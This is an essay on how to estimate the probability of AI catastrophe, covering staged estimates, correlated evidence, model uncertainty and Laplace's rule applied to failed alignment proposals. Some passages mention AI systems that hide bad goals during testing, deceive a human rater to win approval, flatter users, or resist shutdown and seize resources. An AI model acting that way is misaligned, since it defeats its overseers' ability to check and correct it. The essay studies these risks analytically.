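Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, so that people frozen after death would one day live again. Kaufman replies that he had done what Yudkowsky asks. Each of his probabilities assumed that nothing earlier had gone wrong. For example, he gave little weight to the danger that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to do it at all would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes and found them negligible, putting the chance of reviving the frozen body directly at less than 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to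 work, and would have signed up if his estimate had passed a threshold he set before building the model.

He admits that middling probabilities distorted his first attempt, which had so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone had a 75% chance of ruining the plan. He also accepts that people struggle to imagine a surprising event and react as they would if it really happened, which he takes as a reason to trust such estimates less.

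Kaufman still thinks the method is generally good. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will become customers by estimating what share will continue at each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison with AI is limited, because a shop can count how many visitors put something in a basket and how many of those pay, but there is no similar data on how often ordinary training makes a superintelligence safe.

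Carlsmith also argues in the method's favour that a short argument may need just as many things to be true as a long one without listing them. For example, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares's book states and defends, among them that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to. It also identifies two equally important premises that the book relies on but barely argues for. The case will look stronger to a reader who considers only the three stated premises. If she gives each 95%, she will put their conjunction at 86%. If she then notices the other two and gives each 80%, she should drop to 55%.

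Carlsmith's replies to Soares suggest that the right number of stages depends on the claim. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be eaten by a shark during a lightning strike requires several nearly independent events, and anyone judging it should separate them. Trump's six stages were different, because being a good campaigner would help him through all of them. Carlsmith would make a shared cause like that a separate premise. For AI, he suggests very fast progress, widespread institutional incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about the subject in general. But he sees no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend much on when the technology arrives or how well governments respond.

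### Does ruin need many things to happen, or does survival?

Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, giving the probability that things go well. Soares points out that this can't correct the bias. In the restated argument, any one of several routes is enough for survival, so assigning middling probabilities to them raises the estimate of survival just as it lowers the estimate of catastrophe in the original. The useful comparison is with an account in which survival requires several things to go right.

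Soares gives an example, without endorsing its numbers. Suppose humanity will be alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture approaches alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be reasonable might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of meeting all three is 22.5%, so the chance of ruin is at least 77.5%. The probabilities look as moderate as Carlsmith's, but here they make survival the unlikely outcome.

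This version makes the strong claim that lacking any one item is enough to cause ruin. Carlsmith objects that humanity would have some chance of surviving with less than 20 years, and that a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Too little time is a sufficient cause of ruin only if even competent researchers facing a fairly easy problem would almost certainly fail in 19 years. The supposed single cause therefore depends on another chain of premises about how long the work takes, whether developers would wait for it, and what a system does if the work isn't finished.

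If each missing item led to ruin only half the time, independently of the others, the chance of survival in Soares's example would be 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.8, or 52.5%, assuming nothing else goes wrong. The chance of ruin would fall from 77.5% to 47.5%.

The items on a survival list can also share causes, as Soares has acknowledged elsewhere. A world competent enough to solve one of the problems would be more likely to solve the rest, so survival is more probable than the product of the separate probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to handle all such problems, then listing more of them can't push the chance of survival much below 10%. Soares remains very pessimistic because he thinks the chance of that much competence is low.

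Carlsmith's premises describe what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while the survival list describes what must go right to prevent one. Neither division is neutral, because choosing between them requires a view of what would happen if nobody did anything special about alignment, and that is much of what the two sides disagree about.

### Adding up too many routes

The opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy is to list many routes to an outcome and give each a modest probability. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%, which still sounds alarming even though no single route is likely.

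The true figure may be much lower because the routes share a requirement. Suppose the ten routes to catastrophe include engineered diseases, attacks on power grids and manipulation of governments, and all ten require a superintelligence with goals that conflict with human survival. If the chance of such a system is 20%, the chance of catastrophe by any of these routes can't exceed 20%, no matter how many routes there are. Extra routes affect only the chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe once it exists.

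People can make this mistake without noticing. Kaufman describes someone who gives a 50% chance to going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These answers are consistent only if the country would fight both or neither. Otherwise, the answers for Russia and China imply that the chance of war is above 50%, which contradicts the first answer.

The same error can make survival look more likely than it is. An optimist can list ordinary training, better methods, warning signs, regulation and technical obstacles, give each a fair chance of saving humanity, and conclude that at least one will work. But if the same hidden deception would defeat several of them, humanity has much less protection than the length of the list suggests.

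### Experiments on splitting an event

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed event to be more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. They described a woman called Linda to 142 students as bright, outspoken and deeply concerned with discrimination, then asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

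Another of their experiments involved 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. Although the invasion was an extra condition, it gave people a reason for the break and made it seem more than three times as likely. A vivid account of AI catastrophe, or of how everything turns out well, could have the same effect on readers.

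In 1973, Maya Bar-Hillel found a similar tendency using bets on coloured marbles instead of a story. Each marble went back in the bag before the next draw. Most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). Most also preferred that single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%). They overestimated the chance of seven successes in a row and underestimated the chance of at least one success in seven draws. When the probability of each step is known, multiplying corrects both mistakes.

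Leaving possibilities off a list distorts judgment too. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. The full diagram had six named causes, including the battery and the fuel system, and a branch for all other problems. People attributed 7.8% of failures to this last branch. Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so the "other" branch had to cover those causes as well. Going by the first group's answers, its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. This supports Harms's concern about routes to catastrophe that a staged estimate doesn't list, though an incomplete list of ways to survive would mislead people just as easily.

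Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) examined how probability estimates change when people judge the parts of a category separately. Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American had died of various causes. Those who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. Dividing unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%. An author can therefore make catastrophe look more likely by naming many ways it could happen, even if the general category already included them all.

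None of these experiments directly tests the multiple-stage fallacy, because no participant had to estimate a long series of conditional probabilities and multiply them. The closest evidence about AI comes from a group of superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's six premises in 2023. Their median probabilities were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Asked how likely it was that all six were true, they gave a median of 1%. The gap fits the idea that multiplying lowers an estimate, but it may be partly statistical, because the product of the medians for separate questions needn't equal the median for all six together.

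### Checks that catch both errors

The superforecasters' two answers suggest estimating the whole event directly as well as in stages. When the two estimates differ, the estimator has to find out why before trusting either. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44% but put catastrophe at 65%. For those answers to be consistent, he would need to think catastrophe about 38% likely if at least one premise were false. If he can't name routes to catastrophe that would justify 38%, either some of his six numbers are too low or his 65% is too high.

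Merging or splitting stages should not change the final probability, and dropping a requirement should never lower it. Carlsmith's three-premise version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so its product should be at least as high as that of the six-premise version. But the three-premise version gives 4.6% and the six-premise version gives 5.1%. The difference is small enough to come from rounding, and he reports both as about 5%, but a larger one would have revealed a mistake.

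Counting cases also helps. In the 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about the health of men in a survey. When asked for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made that mistake. Someone estimating AI risk can count cases by imagining 1,000 futures and asking, at each stage, which ones are left and what they have in common.

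The most useful check may be to write out all the outcomes, including the good ones, as routes that exclude each other and add up to 100%. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers look like this:

| What happens | Futures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 100 |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 630 |
| Ordinary training fails, but better methods work | 189 |
| All methods fail, but people shut the systems down | 49 |
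| People don't shut them down, but the systems can't defeat humanity | 6 |
| Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 26 |

Each future appears only once in this table, which prevents double counting. The third row is a judgment about the 270 futures in which ordinary training has already failed. Much of the optimism depends on ordinary training, which accounts for 630 of the 974 futures in which misaligned AI causes no catastrophe. If its chance of working were 30% instead of 70%, and nothing else changed, the last row would rise from 26 to 60. The rise would be larger if the failure of ordinary training also made better methods and a successful shutdown less likely.

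## Independent evidence, shared assumptions and the chance that the argument is unsound

A chain of premises may not describe why anyone expects catastrophe. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard statement of the argument, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that people who expect ruin came to that view through many lines of evidence, not really through a neat deduction, and that the observations that weighed most with them differ from person to person.

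He wrote out five premises anyway. Three of them begin "as a strong default", and he saw that a critic could accept all three and still doubt that together they make ruin very likely. One of his replies was to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough, but then the critic can doubt the three premises instead. His other reply was to switch to a probabilistic argument, in which extra supporting evidence normally raises the probability of the claim. Adding a premise to a chain can only lower the probability that the whole chain is true.

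### Chains and cables

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Charles Sanders Peirce advised philosophers to imitate the successful sciences and to trust the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He wanted reasoning to resemble "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", as long as the fibres were numerous enough and closely connected. Haack (2020) explains in *From the Chain to the Cable* that Peirce was criticising Descartes, who modelled philosophy on mathematical proof and so made it depend on a single line of inference.

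Under Bayes' rule, many weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. If the pieces are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence here means that once we know whether the claim is true, seeing one piece doesn't change how likely we are to see the others. Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 1% probability and then meets ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first piece raises her probability to only about 3%. All ten have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which moves her odds from 99 to 1 against to about 596 to 1 in favour, a probability of 99.8%.

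A single piece of evidence can be far stronger, like the newspaper report of the winning lottery ticket. Mark Xu argues in *strong evidence is common* that people meet such evidence all the time. He puts the prior odds that a stranger has his name at a generous one in a million, but someone who has just heard him introduce himself would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". The introduction therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

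Marcello Herreshoff, replying to Xu, thought the example had a hidden difficulty. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, inspecting a driving licence can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a stranger's name. Herreshoff said that evidence with an enormous likelihood ratio often makes an improbable idea worth considering, but much less often makes an idea already worth considering nearly certain. The published arguments about AI could have done the first. Someone who once gave human extinction by machine a chance of one in a million and now gives it 10% has responded to evidence with a ratio of about 111,000. To reach 99%, she would need evidence with a further ratio of 891, and it would have to count against the alternatives that the earlier evidence failed to rule out.

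In the same discussion, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, warned that people become overconfident when they use many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them. For example, a trader's excellent year on the stock market is weaker evidence of skill than 250 independent days of good results would be. Markets often favour one kind of strategy for a long time, so the same piece of luck may explain most of those days.

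### The ceiling that a shared assumption sets

Suppose a farmer dips ten test strips from one packet into his well, and all ten turn blue. If one packet in five is spoiled, and spoiled strips turn blue in any water, he learns almost nothing from the tenth strip that he had not learned by the fifth.

The same holds for the ten lines of evidence about catastrophe if they rest on a shared assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 20% chance of being false, whether or not catastrophe is coming, and that all ten lines would appear if it were false. The probability of seeing all ten is then at least 20% if catastrophe isn't coming, and at most 100% if it is. So the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 100 ÷ 20, or 5, and the reader who began at 1% ends at no more than about 5%, instead of 99.8%.

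The next table shows how the total approaches this ceiling. It uses the most favorable case for the evidence, in which each line is certain to appear if catastrophe is coming. If catastrophe isn't coming and the shared assumption is true, each line has a one in three chance of appearing.

| Lines of evidence | Ratio if independent | Probability, from 1% | Ratio with the shared 20% doubt | Probability, from 1% |
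|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3% | 3.5 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 27 | 21% | 4.4 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 243 | 71% | 4.9 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.8% | 5.0 | 4.8% |

A higher prior raises the final probability but doesn't remove the ceiling. A ratio of 5 takes a reader from 10% to 36%, or from 50% to 83%. To reach 99% from even odds, she would have to put the chance of a shared failure like this at about 1% or less.

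More agreement can even weaken the case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau et al., 2016) analyses situations in which unanimous evidence should reduce confidence because it suggests a fault in the whole procedure. Suppose each line in the example instead has a 90% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't, with the same 20% chance that all of them appear regardless. The combined ratio then rises to about 3.5 with three lines but falls to 2.4 with ten. Ten independent lines that each appear 90% of the time would all appear only 35% of the time, so seeing all ten makes a shared fault more likely.

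Gunn and colleagues found that even low rates of systemic failure make high confidence very hard to achieve. One of their examples is a test used in cryptography to check whether a large number is prime. Repeating the test should make a mistake extremely unlikely, but a fault that affects every repetition limits how far the error rate can fall. They concluded that some published analyses understate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, or about a trillion trillion.

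To get past the ceiling, the reader needs evidence that doesn't depend on the shared assumption. An eleventh line of evidence that does depend on it would leave her at about 5%. If that line had the same modest likelihood ratio of 3 but didn't depend on the assumption, it would raise the combined ratio to 15 and her probability to 13%.

### What the lines for catastrophe have in common

Bensinger notes that many of his supporting arguments bear on several premises, so where he lists them is partly arbitrary. This overlap is a reason for caution about counting the arguments separately.

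Several of them assume that very difficult work requires a mind that steers the world towards outcomes. This assumption supports the expectations that capable AI systems will gather resources and resist being switched off, and that nobody will easily get useful work out of them without these dangers. Bensinger defends a modest version of it, in which a system can steer towards outcomes without resembling a human, having one fixed goal or having any picture of itself. This version is more likely to be true, but a system that fits it might not resist its makers, just as the AI that stopped building a bridge when the client cancelled did not.

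He argues from evolution at least twice. Evolution produced human scientists, who have goals, so training may produce artificial scientists that have goals too. It also gave people their wide sympathies through a history full of accidents, which AI training is unlikely to repeat. Both arguments assume that natural selection is a good guide to AI training. The facts about human evolution would be the same even if that assumption were false, so they don't support it.

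Arguments that seem even less related can both depend on how fast AI progresses. Bensinger says that much of the danger comes from time pressure, and that with decades to work on human-level scientific AI, people would have far more room to try things and fail. He also says that arguments for rapid jumps in ability are possibly the main reason MIRI is more pessimistic than others about governments. A reader who counts "the technical problem is hard to solve in time" and "governments won't cope" as two reasons for pessimism may therefore be counting one belief about speed twice.

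If a small group of researchers who talk to each other decides which considerations count as evidence, a mistake in their shared outlook can affect every item they select. Peirce thought that when "disciplined and candid minds" examine a theory carefully and refuse to accept it, its author ought to feel some doubt. Many AI researchers have heard at least the outline of MIRI's case and still put the chance of catastrophe nearer 10%. Their disagreement is a weaker reason for doubt because not all of them have examined the case carefully.

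None of these assumptions is obviously false, and the 20% chance of failure is only an illustration. Some lines of evidence would still hold if one assumption failed. For example, if evolution turned out to be a bad guide, that would not affect the argument that a clever system would hide bad goals during testing. A careful calculation would group the evidence by the assumptions it needs, limit how much each group can count, and only then multiply.

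Evidence for optimism can also rest on a shared assumption. Friendly conversation, good behaviour in tests and obedience to instructions are all reassuring only if a system's behaviour now reveals what it would do with real power. If a dangerous system had a 20% chance of looking this good however many such observations we made, they could favour safety by a likelihood ratio of at most 5. A person who began at even odds couldn't get the risk below about 17%. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives the example of its author saying "no" when someone asks whether he is evil. This should shift the odds by less than a factor of two, because most evil people would also say "no".

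### Allowing for a flawed argument

A person can accept that an argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 99% probable and still doubt that it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to account for that doubt. The paper deals with claims that disaster is very unlikely, such as a scientific report that puts the chance at one in a billion. It points out that this figure is the chance of disaster if the report's argument has no serious flaw.

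Call the catastrophe X. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and the argument is unsound. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to the probability of X. Splitting each of them with the product rule gives

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

In their example, a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the disaster happens if it is. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, so nearly all the estimated risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

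A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. That range is a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly small ones in rounding or copying.

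They divide the possible flaws into three kinds: an inadequate background theory, a model that applies the theory badly to the case, and mistakes in the calculations. In a prediction about an asteroid, the theory is a theory of gravity, and the model includes assumptions about which bodies matter and how fast they are moving. The probability that the whole argument is sound is the product of the probabilities that each part is sound.

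Doubt about the argument for AI catastrophe lies almost entirely in its theory and its model rather than its calculations. The theory is that sufficiently capable minds pursue goals and want resources. The model is that present training methods, pushed far enough, will produce such a mind, and that people won't survive its pursuit of its goals. A reader who is 90% sure of the theory, and 90% sure of the model if the theory is right, should give the argument about an 80% chance of being sound.

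If the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and catastrophe has a 99% chance if it is sound, the first term of the formula is 79.2%. The total is about 79% if catastrophe has a 1% chance when the argument is unsound, and about 89% if it has a 50% chance. Ord and colleagues note that their correction raises extremely low estimates as well as lowering extremely high ones.

Doubt about one's own argument also affects the estimate from Bentham's Bulldog, whose figures imply a risk of about 2.9% if somebody builds superintelligent agents. Suppose he gave his reasoning an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk was 50% if it wasn't. His total would then be about 12%. This doubt moves his estimate and Yudkowsky's away from the extremes by similar amounts.

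This correction applies only to a figure that leaves out the chance of error. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky's figure is 99%. If that already includes all of Yudkowsky's doubts, reducing it again would count them twice. The formula then shows what he must believe to reach 99%, which is either that his argument is at least 99% likely to be sound or that catastrophe is very likely for other reasons.

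Adding an independent argument lowers the chance that every argument is unsound. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 4%. But if half of each 20% comes from a doubtful assumption they share, that chance is about 11%. Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption could not bring the chance that all of them are unsound below 10%.

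### What to expect if the argument fails

Of these values, people are least likely to state P(X given unsound). The table gives the total probability of catastrophe for several values of it, assuming a 99% probability if the argument is sound.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if the risk is 1% when it is unsound | Total if 10% | Total if 50% | Total if 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 28% | 60% | 92% |
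| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The difference between the columns matters little to someone who is nearly certain that the argument is sound, but it matters a lot to someone who finds the argument weak. Two people who both give it a 20% chance of being sound could put the risk of catastrophe at 21% and 92%. Going over the argument again would do little to bring their estimates closer, because they disagree about what to expect from superintelligence when there is no good argument either way.

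Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, has argued that ignorance about a system is no reason to expect good outcomes. He contrasts aviation, where success is normal and a crash usually takes several failures at once, with a new computer program, which usually fails the first time it runs. Fixing the first bug often reveals another. Someone who knows nothing about a particular new program should therefore expect it to fail, even without knowing which bug will stop it. Similarly, Harms argues in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the story in which people stay in power also has many weak points, and that we should doubt we have found them all.

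Yudkowsky goes further in an exchange with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, arguing that any consistent account of how a system works inside will lead to a less optimistic forecast than a list of attractive features that nobody has checked for compatibility. Another participant gave the example of cultured meat, where changing the size of the tank used to grow the cells improves some measures but worsens others, yet hopeful projections assume large improvements on all of them together.

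Shah accepts the general point but denies that it supports near-certainty. Someone who freely combined the most hopeful features imaginable would put the risk at about zero. Shah's own estimate is far higher, so he can't be making that mistake in its pure form, and "the risk is more than about zero" is a very weak conclusion. He also argues that treating features as independent can make people either too hopeful or not hopeful enough. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying suggests that a quarter are both, when none are. But half are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so multiplying suggests that one in eight is both, when one in four is. His practical example is the video game Dota 2, which seemed to require an algorithm with separate abilities for long-term planning, teamwork and coping with hidden information. In 2019, OpenAI's system beat the world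 champions after training at enormous scale with a fairly general method.

Yudkowsky's warning applies most strongly to a particular alignment plan whose supporters have never worked out the details. It is less useful for estimating P(X given unsound), because that depends on which part of the case for catastrophe is wrong. If difficult work turns out not to require a mind that steers the world, survival may not require a clever plan, and the remaining danger would come mainly from misuse or a gradual loss of control. If the only mistake is in the comparison with evolution, nobody knows what goals training would produce, and the danger could still be large. A reader who considers these two flaws equally likely, and assigns them risks of 5% and 50% respectively, gets an average of 27.5%. If she gives the argument an 80% chance of being sound, her total risk estimate is about 85%.

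Others argue from the fact that no technology has yet killed everyone. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that we should go ahead with it. The blogger Scott Alexander answered him in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what the aliens wanted would reassure nobody. Listing a hundred possible motives, only one of them murderous, wouldn't make the danger 1%, since the motives needn't be equally likely.

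Alexander considers a better argument that Cowen could have made from past cases. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, he says, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. He concludes that choosing a base rate takes as much argument as any other approach to the question. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%.

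Both records are less clear than his summary suggests. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived at the same time for hundreds of thousands of years, and anthropologists often don't know why an early human species disappeared. The record of inventions is solid, but if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it. Most of the hundred inventions also couldn't act on their own, so they are poor evidence about a machine that can. Still, the two records suggest that P(X given unsound) shouldn't be very close to 0 or 1 until somebody shows which cases resemble AI.

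Cowen also argues, without relying on history, that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society copes, so people become gloomier the longer they discuss the future in detail. If he is right, people would tell detailed stories of catastrophe whether or not one was coming, so the stories would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Yudkowsky has noticed the same pattern, but he thinks optimists stay abstract because their hopes look obviously wrong as soon as they describe anything concrete. A fair test would be to compare old, detailed forecasts of disaster and of success with what happened. Until someone does that for forecasts like those about AI, the link between detail and pessimism supports neither explanation over the other.

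### When missing proof counts against a claim

Bentham's Bulldog complains that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that extreme pessimism is justified. Harms replies that inconclusive evidence is "a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves", since a claim can be true before anyone has proved it. Alexander makes a similar point about early 2020, when people said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans. Nobody had yet done the studies, so the lack of evidence was almost no reason to doubt that it could.

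Both are right about such cases, but missing proof does count against a claim when we would expect to have proof by now if the claim were true. Before anyone had looked for human transmission, proof was almost certain to be missing whether or not transmission happened, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Suppose doctors had then followed thousands of patients' families with a method that had a 95% chance of detecting transmission if it occurred. Finding no transmission would have had a ratio of about 0.05, strong evidence that the virus didn't spread that way.

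*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) gives conditions under which one more weak success makes a hypothesis less probable, because it reveals how much effort people have put in without finding anything stronger. Suppose a company reports a small trial of a sleeping pill, with a result twice as likely if the pill works. Someone who began at even odds should now be 67% confident that it works. The company then reports a second small success, and she learns that it only runs a second small trial when it is also paying for a large one. The large trial had a 90% chance of succeeding if the pill works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The company would have announced a success, so she can infer that the large trial failed. The combined ratio is now 2 × 2 × (10 ÷ 90), or 0.44, and her confidence should drop to 31%. Losing confidence after seeing weak supporting evidence is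 therefore sometimes correct, though psychologists had treated it as simply a mistake.

How far this applies to AI catastrophe depends on what kind of proof was possible. If MIRI is right that nobody would survive a failure in the decisive test, we would lack decisive proof whether the thesis was true or false, so the lack of it should hardly change anyone's confidence. A reader might instead think that a true thesis had a 30% chance of producing, by now, an argument or experiment that convinced most experts, and that a false one had no chance. The absence of such an argument or experiment would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which would lower her confidence in the thesis from 50% to 41%, or from 10% to 7%.

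The ratio can be much further from 1 for parts of the case that researchers can test on existing systems, such as the claim that ordinary training sometimes produces a goal that a model hides. A long and careful search that found no such goal would be strong evidence against that claim.

Harms's principle also protects his opponents. Nobody has proved that any method will align a superintelligence, but that alone doesn't make it probable that every method will fail. A government may still refuse to allow an unproven method, as drug regulators refuse to approve untested medicines without believing that each one is poisonous. Such a rule determines what people may do while the evidence is inconclusive, but doesn't change how probable it is that the methods will fail.

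## What a record of failed alignment proposals implies about the next one

Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares became pessimistic because they searched for years for a way to align a superintelligence and found none. A failed search is better evidence than a mere lack of proof, but how much better depends on how they judged the proposals and why the proposals failed.

### The argument and an objection to it

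In the comments under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader wrote that he had wondered for years why Yudkowsky is so much more confident than other researchers. He once asked Yudkowsky at a conference and got an answer about rockets that didn't seem to him to explain anything. His best explanation was that Yudkowsky has thought about alignment for years and believes every proposal he has seen fails. The reader doubted that this was enough, because many capable researchers know of no proposal they expect to work and are nowhere near 99% confident of catastrophe.

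A defender replied that those researchers make a mistake Yudkowsky avoids, because they place a lot of hope in possibilities nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky has his own version of MIRI's lottery comparison, in which someone claims a 50% chance of winning because he will either win or not. He thinks people who are unsure about AI shouldn't "milk their uncertainty" to expect good outcomes. Bensinger quoted an earlier exchange on the subject between Yudkowsky and Aryeh Englander, a researcher who models AI risk. The reader remembered that exchange and still thought Yudkowsky was wrong. In the reader's view, it is overconfident to move to 99% because no proposal one has considered seems to work, and it is worse to tell people who hold back that they are the ones making a mistake.

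The lottery comparison is a reason to avoid unearned optimism, but it can't justify the 99% figure. If the search for an alignment solution justifies that figure, the failed proposals themselves must be strong enough evidence for it.

### What the record contains

Nobody keeps an agreed list of failed alignment proposals, and people who appeal to the record have several different things in mind.

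Critics rejected many proposals by argument alone, so each rejection is only as reliable as the argument behind it. One simple proposal was to train a system to predict how a person would rate any behaviour, then train another to produce behaviour with high predicted ratings. If both became superhuman, the second would do whatever made a person press the approval button, and deceiving the person might work better than helping. Few researchers expected this design to work, so its failure is weak evidence about more serious proposals.

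Researchers have tried other methods on weak systems, and some have partly worked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots much more useful, but Harms points out that training on human approval also made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. He also mentions interpretability, the attempt to understand what a model is doing by studying its internal workings. Neel Nanda, one of the field's pioneers, and the research group Redwood Research have lowered their ambitions for the most detailed version. A prediction market gave only a 21% chance that anyone would fully interpret GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by 2028. These methods have achieved less than some people hoped, but they could still be useful parts of a later proposal.

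MIRI has also given up on some of its own work. It started a new research programme in 2017 and kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it told supporters that the programme had largely failed, and in 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. These statements are believable because an organisation has little to gain from announcing its own failure. But without the private details, outsiders can't tell whether MIRI met an obstacle that would stop everyone or one small group ran out of good ideas.

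None of these proposals has been tested on a superintelligence, so strictly speaking none has failed or succeeded at its intended task. A list of 20 failures would really be a list of 20 proposals that people judged would fail.

### Predicting from a count of failures

Suppose for now that critics have rejected exactly 20 proposals and were right every time. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, turns a count like this into a forecast:

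chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. It also assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the first trial. After 20 failures and no successes, the next proposal has a 1 in 22 chance of working, or about 4.5%.

But researchers will probably make more than one further proposal. The next one has a 21/22 chance of failing. If it fails, the record contains 21 failures, so the one after that has a 22/23 chance of failing, and so on. The chance that the next 20 all fail is

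21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × … × 40/41 = 21/41

because all the numbers in between cancel. That leaves a 20/41 chance, or about 49%, that at least one of the 20 works. To be 99% sure that all 20 would fail, someone would need a record of about 1,980 failures.

The figure of 20 is made up, and the real count depends on what qualifies as a separate proposal. Counting every variant of training on human ratings separately might give 200 failures, while grouping proposals into families might give six. The next proposal's chance of working would be 1 in 202 after 200 failures and 1 in 8 after six. The count matters much less for the chance that a second search as large as the first succeeds. After *n* failures, the chance that at least one of the next *n* proposals works is *n* ÷ (2*n* + 1), which is 46% for six and just under 50% for 200.

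The rule gives the first proposal a 50% chance before any failures, which favors optimists and is very close to the reasoning Yudkowsky mocks with his lottery example. A more pessimistic person can add imaginary failures to the record at the start. Eight of them lower the first proposal's chance to 10%, and 98 lower it to 1%.

| Chance of the first proposal at the start | Chance of the next one after 20 failures | Chance that at least one of the next 20 works | Failures needed to be 99% sure that the next 20 fail |
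|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 49% | 1,979 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 41% | 1,971 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 14% | 1,881 |

The person in the last row is fairly pessimistic about the next 20 proposals, but little of her pessimism comes from the record. Before any failures, she would have given a 17% chance that at least one of the first 20 proposals would work. Twenty failures lowered her estimate for the next 20 by less than three percentage points.

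### Allowing for the possibility that nothing works

All of these priors spread probability over success rates above zero, so they give no probability to the pessimist's hypothesis that no proposal of this kind can work. Someone who uses the plain rule of succession has therefore dismissed that hypothesis before looking at any evidence.

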